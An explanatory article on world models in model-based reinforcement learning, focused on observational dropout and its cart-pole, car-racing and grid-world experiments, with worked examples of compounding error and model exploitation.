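# World models that learn only what the policy needs: selective prediction in model-based reinforcement learning

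## What is a world model, and what is it usually trained to predict?

A world model is the part of an artificial agent that predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action the agent is about to take. Engineers usually train it on recorded experience to predict everything the agent can observe. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) instead trained the model only to help the agent earn reward, and let the agent see its real environment only occasionally, a technique they called observational dropout. The resulting models were roughly right about some parts of the environment and wrong about others, but the agents often succeeded anyway.

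### Reinforcement learning on a cart

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. One standard test problem is cart-pole swing-up, in which a pole is hinged to a cart on a frictionless track. No motor drives the hinge, so the agent can only push the cart. As *Model-Free Active Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the task, the pole starts out hanging down, and the agent must swing it up and hold it there. The classic cart-pole task involves only the balancing.

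The *state* of this system at any moment consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The *observation* is what the agent receives. In *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (2025), it has five numbers because the sine and cosine of the angle replace the angle. The *action* is a force of up to 10 newtons to either side, which the agent chooses 50 times a second. An *episode* is one run of the task. In the same paper, an evaluation episode lasts at most 1,000 steps (20 seconds). The *reward* is a number the agent receives at every step. Freeman and colleagues, who used the same task, rewarded their agents for keeping the cart near the middle of the track and the pole nearly upright (the cosine of its angle near one). The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns an observation into an action. Freeman and colleagues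 used a tiny network with five inputs, ten hidden units and one output.

Mathematically, the task is a Markov decision process, a tuple

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, d_0, R, \gamma).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For the cart, Newtonian mechanics determines this probability. The distribution of starting states is $d_0$, the reward function is $R$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below one that shrinks later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. If the observation leaves out part of the state, the process is *partially observable*, and the agent has to infer the missing part.

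Running a policy $\pi$ produces a *return*, $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The policy's *value*, $J(\pi)$, is its average return, and the goal of learning is to find a policy with high value. The agent effectively looks $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, which is 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$.

### Learning with a model and without one

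The agent does not know $T$ at the start. Model-free methods adjust the policy, or an estimate of value, directly from the agent's actions and the rewards that followed, without learning $T$. Model-based methods learn an approximation of $T$, called the world model, and use it to choose or improve actions. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the two as ends of a continuum, since many strong agents combine a learned model with model-free techniques.

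The main argument for a model is *sample efficiency*, meaning how little real experience, counted in environment steps or episodes, an agent needs to reach a given performance. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) describes the textbook case, a model-based algorithm called PILCO that learned to swing up a physical cart-pole from 17.5 seconds of experience in total. A second argument is *generalisation*, which means performing well under start states, goals, rewards or dynamics that the agent did not meet in training. If the target position moves a metre to the left, the physics of the cart stays the same, so a model of that physics should remain useful, while a policy tied to the old target would not. Zidan and colleagues make this claim "in principle", a qualification that matters for models that cover only part of the physics.

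Two ways an agent can use a learned model are *planning* and *imagined practice*. In planning, the agent simulates several candidate sequences of actions, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and then plans again from the new observation. In imagined practice, the policy trains on episodes that the model generates. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a controller this way for a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. When they moved it to the real game, it survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 that count as solving the task.

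The remaining use is *filling in missing observations*. If the cart's sensors cut out, the agent can feed the last known state and its own pushes through the model and act on the result until the next reading arrives. Control engineers have long done this with filters, which alternate between a prediction step and a correction step (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). Observational dropout routinely withholds observations during training, so the agent has to act on the model's predictions.

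The term "world model" has spread beyond such agents. Zhu notes that people now apply it to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of some aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory finds no consensus on what a world model should predict and proposes defining it as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under limited computing resources. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) sorts systems by what they support, from local prediction, through simulation good enough for decisions, to revision in light of evidence. In reinforcement learning, the term still has the narrower meaning of a learned function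 that predicts the next observation or state from an observation and an action.

These writers disagree about much, but none of them says a world model must be complete. Zidan and colleagues write that a model need only represent what is "sufficient for useful prediction and control", but the usual training objective does not limit the model to this.

### The standard recipe

The standard recipe starts with data. The agent acts in the real environment, at first perhaps at random, and records transitions $(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1})$: a state, the action taken, and the state that followed. A network $f_\phi$ with adjustable parameters $\phi$ then learns to reproduce the third item from the first two, by minimising a *forward-predictive loss*:

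$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert f_\phi(s_i, a_i) - s_{i+1} \right\rVert^2 .$$

The loss is zero when every predicted next state equals the actual one. Many models output a probability distribution $p_\phi$ over next states instead of a single guess, and training then minimises $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log p_\phi(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i)$. The two losses agree, up to constants, if the distribution is a Gaussian of fixed width. A common variant predicts the change in state and adds it to the old state.

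This formula does not include reward. The loss weights an error in the cart's position the same as an equal error in the pole's angular velocity. It also weights an error in a situation the policy will never face again the same as an equal error in one it faces every second. The task comes in only after fitting, when the agent plans or practises with the model. Often the improved policy then gathers new data and the cycle repeats.

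To train an agent to dodge fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber first collected 10,000 episodes from a random policy. They trained one network to compress each image and another to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die, and only then trained the controller. The first two networks had about 6.1 million parameters in total, compared with 1,088 in the controller.

### Compounding error

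The loss measures predictions one step ahead, but planning and practice need predictions many steps ahead. To make these, the agent feeds each prediction back into the model as the next input, so every error carries into the following step, a problem called *compounding error*.

Suppose a model of the cart-pole adds an error of 0.1 degrees to the pole's angle at every step, and each step lasts a fiftieth of a second. Near the vertical, a pole half a metre long obeys approximately $\ddot\theta = (g/l)\,\theta = 19.6\,\theta$, where $\theta$ is the tilt, $g$ gravity and $l$ the length. A tilt that is already growing therefore grows by about 9 per cent per step. The prediction error grows at the same rate, and after $h$ steps it is roughly $0.1 \times (1.09^h - 1)/0.09$ degrees. The table compares this with a neutral system, which passes errors on unchanged, and a stable one, which shrinks them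 by a tenth at each step.

| Steps ahead | Falling pole (×1.09 per step) | Neutral system (×1.00) | Stable system (×0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1° | 0.1° | 0.1° |
| 10 | 1.5° | 1.0° | 0.65° |
| 25 | 8.5° | 2.5° | 0.93° |
| 50 | 82° | 5.0° | 0.99° |

The 82 degrees are nominal, since the small-tilt formula no longer holds at that angle, but the prediction is useless well before the full second is up. In the stable system, the same model with the same one-step loss is never off by more than a degree. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) found this pattern with trained networks in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, using artificial systems whose stability they could set. Prediction error levelled off quickly in the stable systems, accuracy collapsed in systems near instability, and error in the unstable systems diverged too fast to plot. Across their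 experiments, the system's own dynamics affected long-range error more than any choice about the model.

One remedy is to keep the simulations short and start them from states that really occurred, as Murphy (2024) recommends in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field. Better training also helps. In the robot experiments of *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), longer imagined episodes produced better policies, within the range tested. But one of the comparison models had drifted badly in several trajectories by step 50, and by step 100 its predictions were severely corrupted in all three examples from one set of long tasks. The simplest remedy is a real observation, which resets the accumulated error to zero. On the falling pole, one observation every ten steps would keep the error at about a degree and a half.

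### Model exploitation

Compounding error is a problem because it does not affect all policies equally. Training searches for the policy that scores best inside the model, and a policy can score very well by relying on the model's errors. This is called *model exploitation*, and the high returns it produces disappear in the real environment.

Ha and Schmidhuber ran into this problem in the fireball game. Some of their early controllers moved in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from ever shooting, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. With the model's randomness turned almost off, controllers survived an average of 2,086 steps in the simulation, close to the maximum of 2,100, but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than the 210 of a random policy. Increasing the randomness made the simulation harder to exploit. At the best setting, the simulated score fell to 918 and the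 real one rose to 1,092.

More data and a better fit reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that $\pi$ has the higher value in reality and $\pi'$ has the higher value in the model. For processes with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that every imperfect model is exploitable on any sufficiently rich set of policies, unless the model ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or either the model or reality gives every policy the same value. The proof shows only that such a pair exists. The two policies may differ very little in value, and training may never come across them. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), for instance, predicted and actual returns stayed close on a two-link pendulum task, probably because the agent looked only a few steps ahead and replanned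 at every step.

The same theory yields a length of planning at which large reversals cannot occur. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let $\varepsilon$ be the largest reversal one will tolerate, and let $\delta$ be the greatest distance, over all states and actions, between the model's probabilities for the next state and the true ones (0 for identical, 1 for no overlap). The guarantee holds as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ does not exceed

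$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a model that is off by at most one per cent, $H$ is 11 steps. But $\delta$ is a maximum, so if the model is completely wrong for a single state and action, $H$ falls to 2, however good the model is everywhere else. By this standard, a model that covers only the useful part of the world is hardly better than no model.

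### How much must a model get right?

That standard covers every policy, including those no agent would adopt, so it can be far too strict for a particular job. The forward-predictive loss can be too. For example, suppose a controller pushes the nearly vertical pole in proportion to its tilt and its speed of tilting, so that $\ddot\theta = (19.6 + k_1)\,\theta + k_2\,\dot\theta$. The pole stays up if $k_2$ is negative and $k_1$ is below $-19.6$. If a model replaces the true 19.6 with 39.2, its pole falls much too fast, but any controller that steadies it has $k_1$ below $-39.2$ and so steadies the real pole too. If a model uses 9.8 instead, its pole falls too slowly, and a controller with $k_1 = -15$ and negative $k_2$ steadies the model's pole but drops the real one. Yet the second model has a quarter of the first one's squared error in predicted acceleration, so its forward-predictive loss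 is lower.

Freeman and colleagues made the point more drastically by choosing the model's coefficients at random. For a wide variety of wrong coefficients, a controller that balanced the pole in the model also balanced the real one. They concluded that a model can be quite wrong so long as it is wrong in the right way. They also conceded that balancing is an unusually forgiving task, and that in most real environments an agent could not get by without ever observing its surroundings.

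Predicting everything also takes model capacity and data. Ha and Schmidhuber's model did not keep the number of monsters right, yet the controller trained inside it still solved the game, so some of what the model's six million parameters were trained to reproduce was evidently of no use to the controller. Freeman and colleagues speculated that agents might learn faster, or from less experience, if their models could concentrate on the part of the world that matters. Later theorists defined a model as good enough, or "value equivalent", if it leads to the same value estimates as the real environment, whatever states it predicts.

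The argument for a more general model is that a later task may require information the current policy doesn't need, and we can't tell from the reward which omissions are safe. This leaves open how much of the world a model must predict accurately.

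## How can a world model be learned from reward alone?

Freeman and colleagues trained a world model by making the agent depend on it. An agent that sees its surroundings at every step has little need of predicted observations, so they withheld most of the real observations and gave the policy the model's output instead. The policy could then score well only if that output led it to good actions, so the reward, rather than a choice made in advance, determined which parts of the world the model learned to predict. They called the method "observational dropout" after dropout, a standard training method that randomly switches off units of a neural network.

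### One step of the procedure

The agent consists of a policy $\pi$ with weights $\theta$ and a world model $M$ with weights $\phi$. It also keeps an *internal observation*, the numbers the policy acts on, which have the same format whether they come from the real environment or the model. The designer fixes the peek probability $p$, and each step then runs as follows.

1. The policy takes the internal observation and chooses an action.
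2. The real environment responds to that action, moves to its next state and yields a reward.
3. The world model takes the same internal observation and the same action, and outputs its own version of the next observation.
4. The program draws a random number $r$ between 0 and 1. If $r$ is below $p$, the real observation becomes the new internal observation. Otherwise the model's output does.

Here is an invented stretch of cart-pole at $p = 10\%$, starting just after a real observation.

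| Step | Draw $r$ | Real tilt | Tilt the policy receives | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 5.0° | 5.0° | real cart |
| 1 | 0.62 | 5.4° | 5.3° | model, starting from 5.0° |
| 2 | 0.35 | 5.7° | 5.4° | model, starting from 5.3° |
| 3 | 0.88 | 5.8° | 5.4° | model, starting from 5.4° |
| 4 | 0.04 | 5.6° | 5.6° | real cart |
| 5 | 0.51 | 5.2° | 5.3° | model, starting from 5.6° |

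The models in these experiments have no memory apart from the internal observation. Between real readings, each model uses its last output as its next input, so errors compound as they do in planning. At step 4, resynchronisation removes all the accumulated error, because the real reading replaces the number from which the next prediction starts.

The real cart keeps moving while the policy acts on the model's output. At steps 1 to 3, it responds to pushes that the policy chose for the model's predicted tilt, which differs slightly from the real one. The model's weights can affect the reward only through those pushes.

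### The augmented decision process

Formally, observational dropout turns the original Markov decision process into a new one whose state is a pair, $(s_{\text{orig}}, s_{\text{model}})$. The first entry is the true state of the environment and the second is the internal observation. After action $a^t$ the pair becomes

$$
(s_{\text{orig}}, s_{\text{model}})^{t+1} =
\begin{cases}
(s_{\text{orig}}^{t+1},\; s_{\text{orig}}^{t+1}) & \text{if } r < p,\\
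(s_{\text{orig}}^{t+1},\; s_{\text{model}}^{t+1}) & \text{if } r \ge p,
\end{cases}
\qquad r \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1),
$$

where $s_{\text{orig}}^{t+1}$ comes from the real dynamics $T(\cdot \mid s_{\text{orig}}^{t}, a^{t})$ and $s_{\text{model}}^{t+1}$ from the world model $M(s_{\text{model}}^{t}, a^{t}; \phi)$.

The inequality in the paper's equation is reversed. As written, the agent gets the real state when $p < r$, which happens with probability $1-p$, so an agent with a peek probability of 5 per cent would see the real cart 95 per cent of the time. In the paper's text and on Freeman and colleagues' poster, the agent sees the real environment with probability $p$ and the model's version with probability $1-p$. The rule above follows the text.

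The policy receives only the second entry of the pair, so the new process is partially observable even when the original was not. The reward depends only on the first entry:

$$R'(s'^{\,t}, a^t, s'^{\,t+1}) = R(s_{\text{orig}}^{t}, a^t, s_{\text{orig}}^{t+1}), \qquad s' = (s_{\text{orig}}, s_{\text{model}}).$$

This rules out the simplest kind of model exploitation, because a model gets no reward for predicting an upright pole while the real pole hangs down.

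Training searches for the $\theta$ and $\phi$ that together give the highest total reward in the new process. The model learns only when $0 < p < 1$. At $p = 1$ the policy never receives the model's output, so $\phi$ has no effect on total reward. At $p = 0$ the agent receives no information from the real environment.

The procedure also makes the distinction between model-based and model-free learning less clear. Freeman and colleagues point out that one can treat the policy and the world model as a single large policy and train it with model-free methods, which is in effect how they learned their world model.

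### No reward for accurate prediction

At every step, the training program has both the real next observation and the model's prediction of it, but it never computes the difference between them, which would be the forward-predictive loss. Even very inaccurate predictions are not penalized if the policy still chooses the right actions.

There is still some indirect pressure towards realism. Suppose the model always placed the pole two degrees too far to the right. The policy could learn to correct for this, but it would wrongly make the same correction to real readings, because nothing in its input marks an observation as real or generated. By contrast, in the missing-observation experiments of *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the model receives a flag with each encoded image that shows whether the observation is valid. Given a flag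 like that, a policy could learn to read real and generated observations differently.

The pressure weakens as $p$ falls, since fewer of the policy's inputs are real. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough policy might learn to decode arbitrary signals from the model, making the pair an odd kind of recurrent network. They kept most of their policies small to prevent this.

They trained every weight from reward in two of their three tasks, cart-pole and a grid world where the agent collects apples and avoids fires. The third task was a car-racing game in which the agent sees images. There, they first trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, on frames from a random policy, and used it to turn each frame into 16 numbers. They then used reward to train the policy and the model of how those numbers change, but reward did not affect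 what the numbers represent.

Hu (2022), in *Neural World Models for Computer Vision*, a thesis on automated driving, uses "observation dropout" to improve the predictions of an ordinary predictive model. Freeman and colleagues' observational dropout instead makes the agent need a model, without directly requiring that model to be accurate. Hu's model can estimate its current state from the past alone, or from the past together with the newest camera image. During training, the program has a 0.25 probability of carrying forward the estimate that ignores the image. This gives the model practice at predicting several steps ahead, though the runs average only 1.3 steps. The loss still penalises any difference between the two estimates, and the driving policy learns by imitating an expert.

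### Training both networks from one score

Freeman and colleagues note that any reinforcement learning method could optimise this objective. They chose population-based REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams proposed in 1992 as a variant of REINFORCE. In ordinary REINFORCE, the policy chooses actions partly at random, and training makes the actions that preceded high reward more probable. The population version randomises the weights instead of the actions. OpenAI's post *evolution strategies* describes a close relative of this method as reinforcement learning in which the agent's "action" is to emit an entire vector of weights.

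Let $z$ be the list of all the weights, $\theta$ and $\phi$ together. The algorithm does not store one value for each weight but a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$. In each generation it draws $N$ complete lists $z^1, \dots, z^N$ from these normal distributions, runs an agent with each list, and records the total reward $F(z^i)$. Only the total matters: as Ha (2017) explains in *Evolving Stable Strategies*, the method ignores when in the episode the reward arrived. It then estimates how the average score would change if each mean and each spread moved a little:

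$$
\nabla_{\mu_j} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(z^i)\,\frac{z^i_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j^2},
\qquad
\nabla_{\sigma_j} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(z^i)\,\frac{(z^i_j - \mu_j)^2 - \sigma_j^2}{\sigma_j^3}.
$$

The means and spreads take a small step in the direction of these estimates, and the next generation begins.

Suppose one weight of the world model has mean 0.50 and spread 0.10, and the population is two. The agent that drew 0.60 scores 520 and the agent that drew 0.40 scores 480. Implementations usually subtract a baseline, here the average score of 500, to reduce noise. Each agent then contributes $20 \times 0.1 / 0.01 = 200$ to the estimate for the mean, and with a learning rate of 0.0001 the mean rises to 0.52. The calculation does not depend on whether 0.52 makes the model's predictions more accurate. The algorithm also handles model and policy weights in the same way, as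 one list. A change to the model is kept if it raises the score when combined with policies near the current average, so the model is fitted to one family of policies from the start.

The method suits observational dropout because it needs no derivatives of the environment, the random draw, or the networks. The grid-world model, for instance, rounds every output to 0 or 1, which would stop ordinary gradient training. The drawback is that each episode yields only one number, from which the algorithm must work out which of many weights contributed to the result. The cart-pole model, which has 30 hidden units, and the tiny policy network have a little over 400 weights in total.

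The scores are also noisy. One agent may start with the pole in a convenient position and get several real observations when it needs them, while a better agent gets none at a critical moment. One common remedy is to replace raw scores with ranks, as Ha's *Visual Evolution Strategies* (2017) recommends. In a population of 101, the worst agent then counts as −0.50 and the best as 0.50, so a single lucky outlier can't dominate the update. Another common remedy is to average several episodes per agent. On a two-legged walker that must cross random terrain, Ha found that averaging 16 episodes raised the final score from 220–230 to more than 300, but required 16 times as much data. Freeman and colleagues used Ha's software and also averaged over episodes.

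| Task | Agents per generation | Episodes per agent | Generations | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 384 | 16 | 10,000 | 61.4 million |
| Grid world | 8 | 4 | 4,000 | 128,000 |
| Car racing | 64 | 4 | 1,000 | 256,000 |

The cart-pole experiment took 61 million episodes, an enormous number for such a simple task, so it is no evidence that learning this way saves experience. Part of that number is due to the optimiser rather than to observational dropout itself. It is still unclear whether such optimisers can handle much larger networks. *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, by Qiu, Gan and colleagues, uses the same family of methods to fine-tune large language models. A passage from the paper, quoted in *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, reports that a population of 30 was enough for billions of parameters, where earlier work had used 10,000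 or more for networks with millions or fewer. But those language models were already extensively trained, and a world model that starts from random weights may be much harder to train.

### How long the agent goes without looking

Each step has the same chance $p$ of a real observation, so the interval between consecutive observations follows a geometric distribution with a mean of $1/p$ steps. At $p = 5\%$ the mean is 20 steps, but the intervals vary widely. About half are 14 steps or shorter. The chance that at least $k$ blind steps follow an observation is $(1-p)^k$, which for $k = 40$ is $0.95^{40}$, or about 13 per cent.

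| Peek probability | Mean interval between looks | At least 10 blind steps | At least 20 | At least 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 steps | 0.1% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 10% | 10 steps | 35% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 20 steps | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 3% | 33 steps | 74% | 54% | 30% |

An episode of 1,000 steps at $p = 5\%$ contains about 50 looks, and about six of them are followed by a blind stretch of 40 steps or more. An agent that can handle only the average gap will therefore struggle several times per episode. The draws are independent, so a long wait does not make a look more likely at the next step.

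Long blind stretches matter disproportionately in an unstable system. With the same model error of 0.1 degrees a step, the model's falling pole and the real one are about 5 degrees apart after 20 blind steps and about 34 degrees apart after 40. The policy can't close this gap, because it pushes both carts identically. Each further blind step multiplies the gap by roughly 1.09 and the chance of still being blind by $1-p$. If the product of these two factors is above one, which happens when $p$ is below $1 - 1/1.09$, or about 8 per cent, the average gap has no finite limit in this approximation. Halving the model's one-step error halves the gap but doesn't change the threshold. Real tilts are bounded, and the threshold depends on how fast the pole falls per step, but the calculation gives a reason to expect trouble at peek probabilities of a few per cent in the parts of a task where errors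 grow.

### An earlier experiment with failing sensors

Twelve years before observational dropout, Marques, Togelius and colleagues (2007), in *Sensorless but not Senseless*, trained a predictor to replace missing sensor readings. Freeman and colleagues cite the work as a manipulation similar to observational dropout. Togelius (2007) describes the experiment in his doctoral thesis, *Optimization, Imitation and Innovation*. A neural network, already evolved to drive reliably, controls a simulated car on a walled track and completes 2.84 laps per trial with working sensors. At each step the sensors have a 20 per cent chance of blacking out for a random number of steps, up to 10 or 20, so the car is blind for roughly half to two thirds of the time. During a blackout, the controller receives the output of a predictor network, which takes its own previous output as input.

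The researchers kept the controller fixed and compared predictors trained on logged driving data to minimise prediction error, predictors evolved for low prediction error, and predictors evolved only for how far the car got. They varied the network from 5 to 25 hidden units and the training set from 7 to 70,000 data points, and repeated most configurations 50 times.

The predictors evolved for driving drove far better than the others but had much higher prediction errors. Across all the predictors, those with larger errors tended to drive better. The same was true in a second task, where the sensors worked but their readings were at least three steps old.

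In a blog post with the paper's title, Togelius (2007) wrote that the evolved predictors "don't actually do any prediction". The networks received only one previous set of readings and one action, too little to predict the next readings well. Togelius tentatively suggests that evolution turned the predictor into an extension of the controller, one that made the car drive more slowly, favour turns to one side, or hit walls with its rear end, a collision it could recover from. According to the thesis, nobody tried a hand-written rule, such as putting the steering and throttle in neutral during a blackout, which might have done better than any of the networks.

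Marques and colleagues evolved the predictor around a finished controller, whereas in observational dropout Freeman and colleagues trained the two together, so that the policy could also adapt to the model. The predictors that Marques and colleagues evolved in 2007 still fitted their controller closely. They worked on tracks that were not used in training but did not work well with other controllers, which Togelius took as a further sign that they were not really predicting the sensors.

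## How well does an agent act when it rarely sees the world?

Freeman and colleagues' agent still solved cart-pole swing-up when it saw only one real observation in ten. Their car-racing agent needed about three in ten. In the grid world, scores depended on both the world model's design and the peek probability. In all these results, the policy and the world model trained together. Training a new policy inside the finished model is a separate, harder test.

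| | Cart-pole swing-up | Car racing | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 5 numbers | 16 numbers compressed from an image | 50 yes-or-no values: apples and fires in a 5×5 window |
| Actions | one sideways force | steering, acceleration, brake | four moves, or stay put |
| Policy | 10 hidden units | 10 hidden units | two layers of 100 and 32 hidden units |
| World model | 30 hidden units | 10 hidden units | convolutional (1,201 weights) or fully connected (10,650) |
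| Competent score | about 500 | about 800 | about 2 |

The scores have different scales, so a score in one task can't be compared with a score in another.

### Cart-pole swing-up

Freeman and colleagues chose swing-up because balancing alone is too easy. A linear policy, whose push is a weighted sum of its inputs, can balance the pole but can't swing it up. Swing-up requires the agent to add energy to the pole at first and remove it once the pole nears the top.

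They trained agents at peek probabilities of 1, 3 and 5 per cent, and at every multiple of ten from 10 to 100 per cent. An average reward above roughly 500 means the agent swings the pole up and balances it most of the time. Agents passed this mark at 10 per cent, and at 5 per cent they solved the task about half the time.

A score of 500 is only meaningful on this paper's scale. *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* (Gaier and Ha, 2019) adapted swing-up from the same earlier code and tuned an ordinary small network with the same optimiser. That agent saw every observation and scored 918. Freeman and colleagues plotted their results on an axis that ends at 650, even for agents that saw everything. The two versions probably count reward or time differently, so an agent that scores 500 isn't necessarily doing half as well as Gaier and Ha's.

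An agent that balances the pole in half its attempts and fails in the other half can also have the same average score as one that always gets the pole up late. Freeman and colleagues' remark that the agent succeeds "half of the time" at 5 per cent suggests the first pattern. They do not report how many separately trained agents contributed to each score, so it is hard to know how much the 5 per cent result depends on a lucky training run.

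Freeman and colleagues checked whether the policy had come to depend on its model's peculiarities. The web version of their paper shows a jointly trained policy that still works with observational dropout switched off, so that it receives every real observation. This is a demonstration with one policy and no score, but it means that the policy had not learned to act only on the model's distorted version of the cart.

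Model size seems to have mattered little. Freeman and colleagues found no meaningful difference when they tried larger networks or extra layers. The appendix lists 30 hidden units, while the main text describes a 120-unit model in a later comparison.

### Car racing

In the car-racing game, the agent sees the track from above and must drive a car over as many of its tiles as possible in the shortest time. Each trial has a newly generated track. Freeman and colleagues took a pretrained autoencoder from Gaier and Ha, according to the appendix. This kind of autoencoder normally adds random noise to its output, but they got better results without it.

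The policy has about 200 weights and the world model fewer than 400. The model takes the 16 numbers and the action and outputs the change in those numbers. An output of zero therefore predicts no change, which is a reasonable first guess when consecutive frames are similar.

Freeman and colleagues tested peek probabilities from 10 to 100 per cent and averaged each score over 100 trials. A score above about 800 means the agent gets round the track with an occasional driving error. The agent could still drive at $p = 30\%$, with 70 per cent of the real frames hidden. By their estimate, scores begin to fall at roughly 40 per cent, so the agent had already lost some of its ability at 30 per cent.

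Gaier and Ha provide a more informative comparison here, because their agents used the same autoencoder and game. With every frame visible and all weights tuned, their best network scored 893, with a standard deviation of 74 across trials. An agent that scores 800 is therefore not far below what a small network can achieve with these 16 numbers.

### Apples, fires and two kinds of model

The grid world is a 12×12 square surrounded by walls, with 30 apples and 30 fires scattered across it. The agent gets 1 point for every step and 6 for every apple, and loses 8 for every fire. It sees only a 5×5 window of the grid and has no memory of what it saw earlier.

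Freeman and colleagues give three reference points for the score. An agent that scores near 0 moves as if at random and meets apples as often as fires. An agent that scores about 2 meets apples two to three times as often as fires. An agent trained on a grid without fires, their stand-in for one that avoids fires perfectly, scores 3. The axis of their score plot stops at 2.5, so no agent trained with observational dropout matched that baseline. On their poster, they list "Discrete environments are hard" among the open problems.

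This experiment compared two designs of world model. The *fully connected* model takes all 50 values in the window and the five possible actions, passes them through 100 hidden units, and outputs all 50 values of the next window. Every output has its own weights. The *convolutional* model uses one small network to predict every cell in the window, for both apples and fires. To predict a cell, the network takes that cell, its four neighbours and the action as input and outputs one number. It has 1,201 weights: 1,000 connecting the ten inputs to 100 hidden units, 100 connecting those units to the output, and 101 offsets.

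Sharing weights might help because a step changes the view by the same rule in every part of the window (a property called *translation symmetry*) and for both kinds of object. When the agent steps right, everything in view shifts one cell to the left, so each cell takes on the old content of its right-hand neighbour. Once the convolutional model has learned this rule, it predicts 40 of the 50 values correctly. The other ten belong to the column that has just come into view. The fully connected model has to learn the rule separately for each of the 40 values, and with only eight agents per generation, the optimiser is far more likely to find one rule than 40.

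The symmetry also prevents the shared network from predicting that an apple will disappear when the agent eats it, because the network has no information about which cell the agent occupies.

Freeman and colleagues report that the convolutional model "reliably" outperformed the fully connected one, even though the fully connected model has nearly nine times as many weights and could represent a more accurate predictor. One of the paper's three reviewers saw "no significant difference" between the two. The reviewer added that a built-in advantage like convolution's disappears with enough data, and asked how much data each model had received. According to the appendix, both trained for 4,000 generations.

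The published scores average over 100 policies and 1,000 episodes, with error bars showing the standard error, which measures uncertainty in the average rather than variation between agents. With 100 policies, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation between them, so the averages can differ clearly even if many fully connected agents outscore many convolutional ones. Freeman and colleagues write that agents with fully connected models could "almost" match the others. The safest reading is that translation symmetry gave a modest advantage to a weak optimiser with a limited budget. The experiment gives no reason to expect the same gap with a stronger optimiser or more training.

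The grid-world policy was also much larger than the other two, with about 8,500 weights. It may have been large enough to decode outputs that do not resemble the real grid, which would help explain why agents with fully connected models scored nearly as well.

### Why scores fall when observations are rare

Cart-pole is deterministic, so a perfect model could keep predicting indefinitely from a single real observation. The agent is limited by the model's error, which grows between observations. By the earlier estimate, the gap between a real and a predicted pole has no finite average when the peek probability is below about 8 per cent. That threshold falls between the setting where the agent succeeds (10 per cent) and the one where it succeeds half the time (5 per cent), though the agreement may be a coincidence.

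In the other two tasks, even a perfect model would eventually lack the information to predict what comes next. For example, it could not predict which way a random track will bend beyond the edge of the image. In one trial at $p = 10\%$, the car-racing model predicted a turn that was not there, and the error lasted until the next real frame arrived. This lack of information is probably one reason the car needed several times as many real observations as the cart.

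If the agent in the grid world stands in the middle of its 5×5 window, it can see two cells in each direction, so its third move in a straight line after a real observation takes it onto a square it has never seen. The chance that it has to choose that move without another observation is $(1-p)^2$, which is 25 per cent at $p = 50\%$ and 81 per cent at $p = 10\%$. The agent can turn back towards squares it has seen, but fewer apples remain there once it has eaten some. About one in five unseen squares holds a fire, so if the model has to give a yes-or-no prediction for such a square, the more likely answer is always that it is safe.

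Rare observations also make training harder. At $p = 1\%$, an agent averages about ten real observations in 1,000 steps, but often gets as few as seven or as many as thirteen. This variation makes its score noisier. Freeman and colleagues expected observational dropout to lower scores for this reason. A poor score at 1 per cent may therefore mean that the optimiser failed to find a good pair of networks, even if one exists.

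High scores at high peek probabilities are equally hard to interpret. If nine observations in ten are real, a policy can do well by tolerating the occasional bad one, whatever the model outputs. Another reviewer described a "sweet spot" between too many real observations, when the agent doesn't need a model, and too few, when it can't keep track of its surroundings. Freeman and colleagues left open the question of which value of $p$ is best, and the answer evidently differs from task to task.

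They also did not report a simple control in which an agent is trained the same way but receives the last real observation again instead of the model's output. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the success at $p = 10\%$ on cart-pole is due to the model and how much to a policy that has learned to act cautiously on old information.

### Larger tasks and later work

All three tasks are small and date from 2019. One reviewer called them "toy problems", and the area chair, who oversaw the reviews, described the paper as a "first step" towards showing that the approach is feasible.

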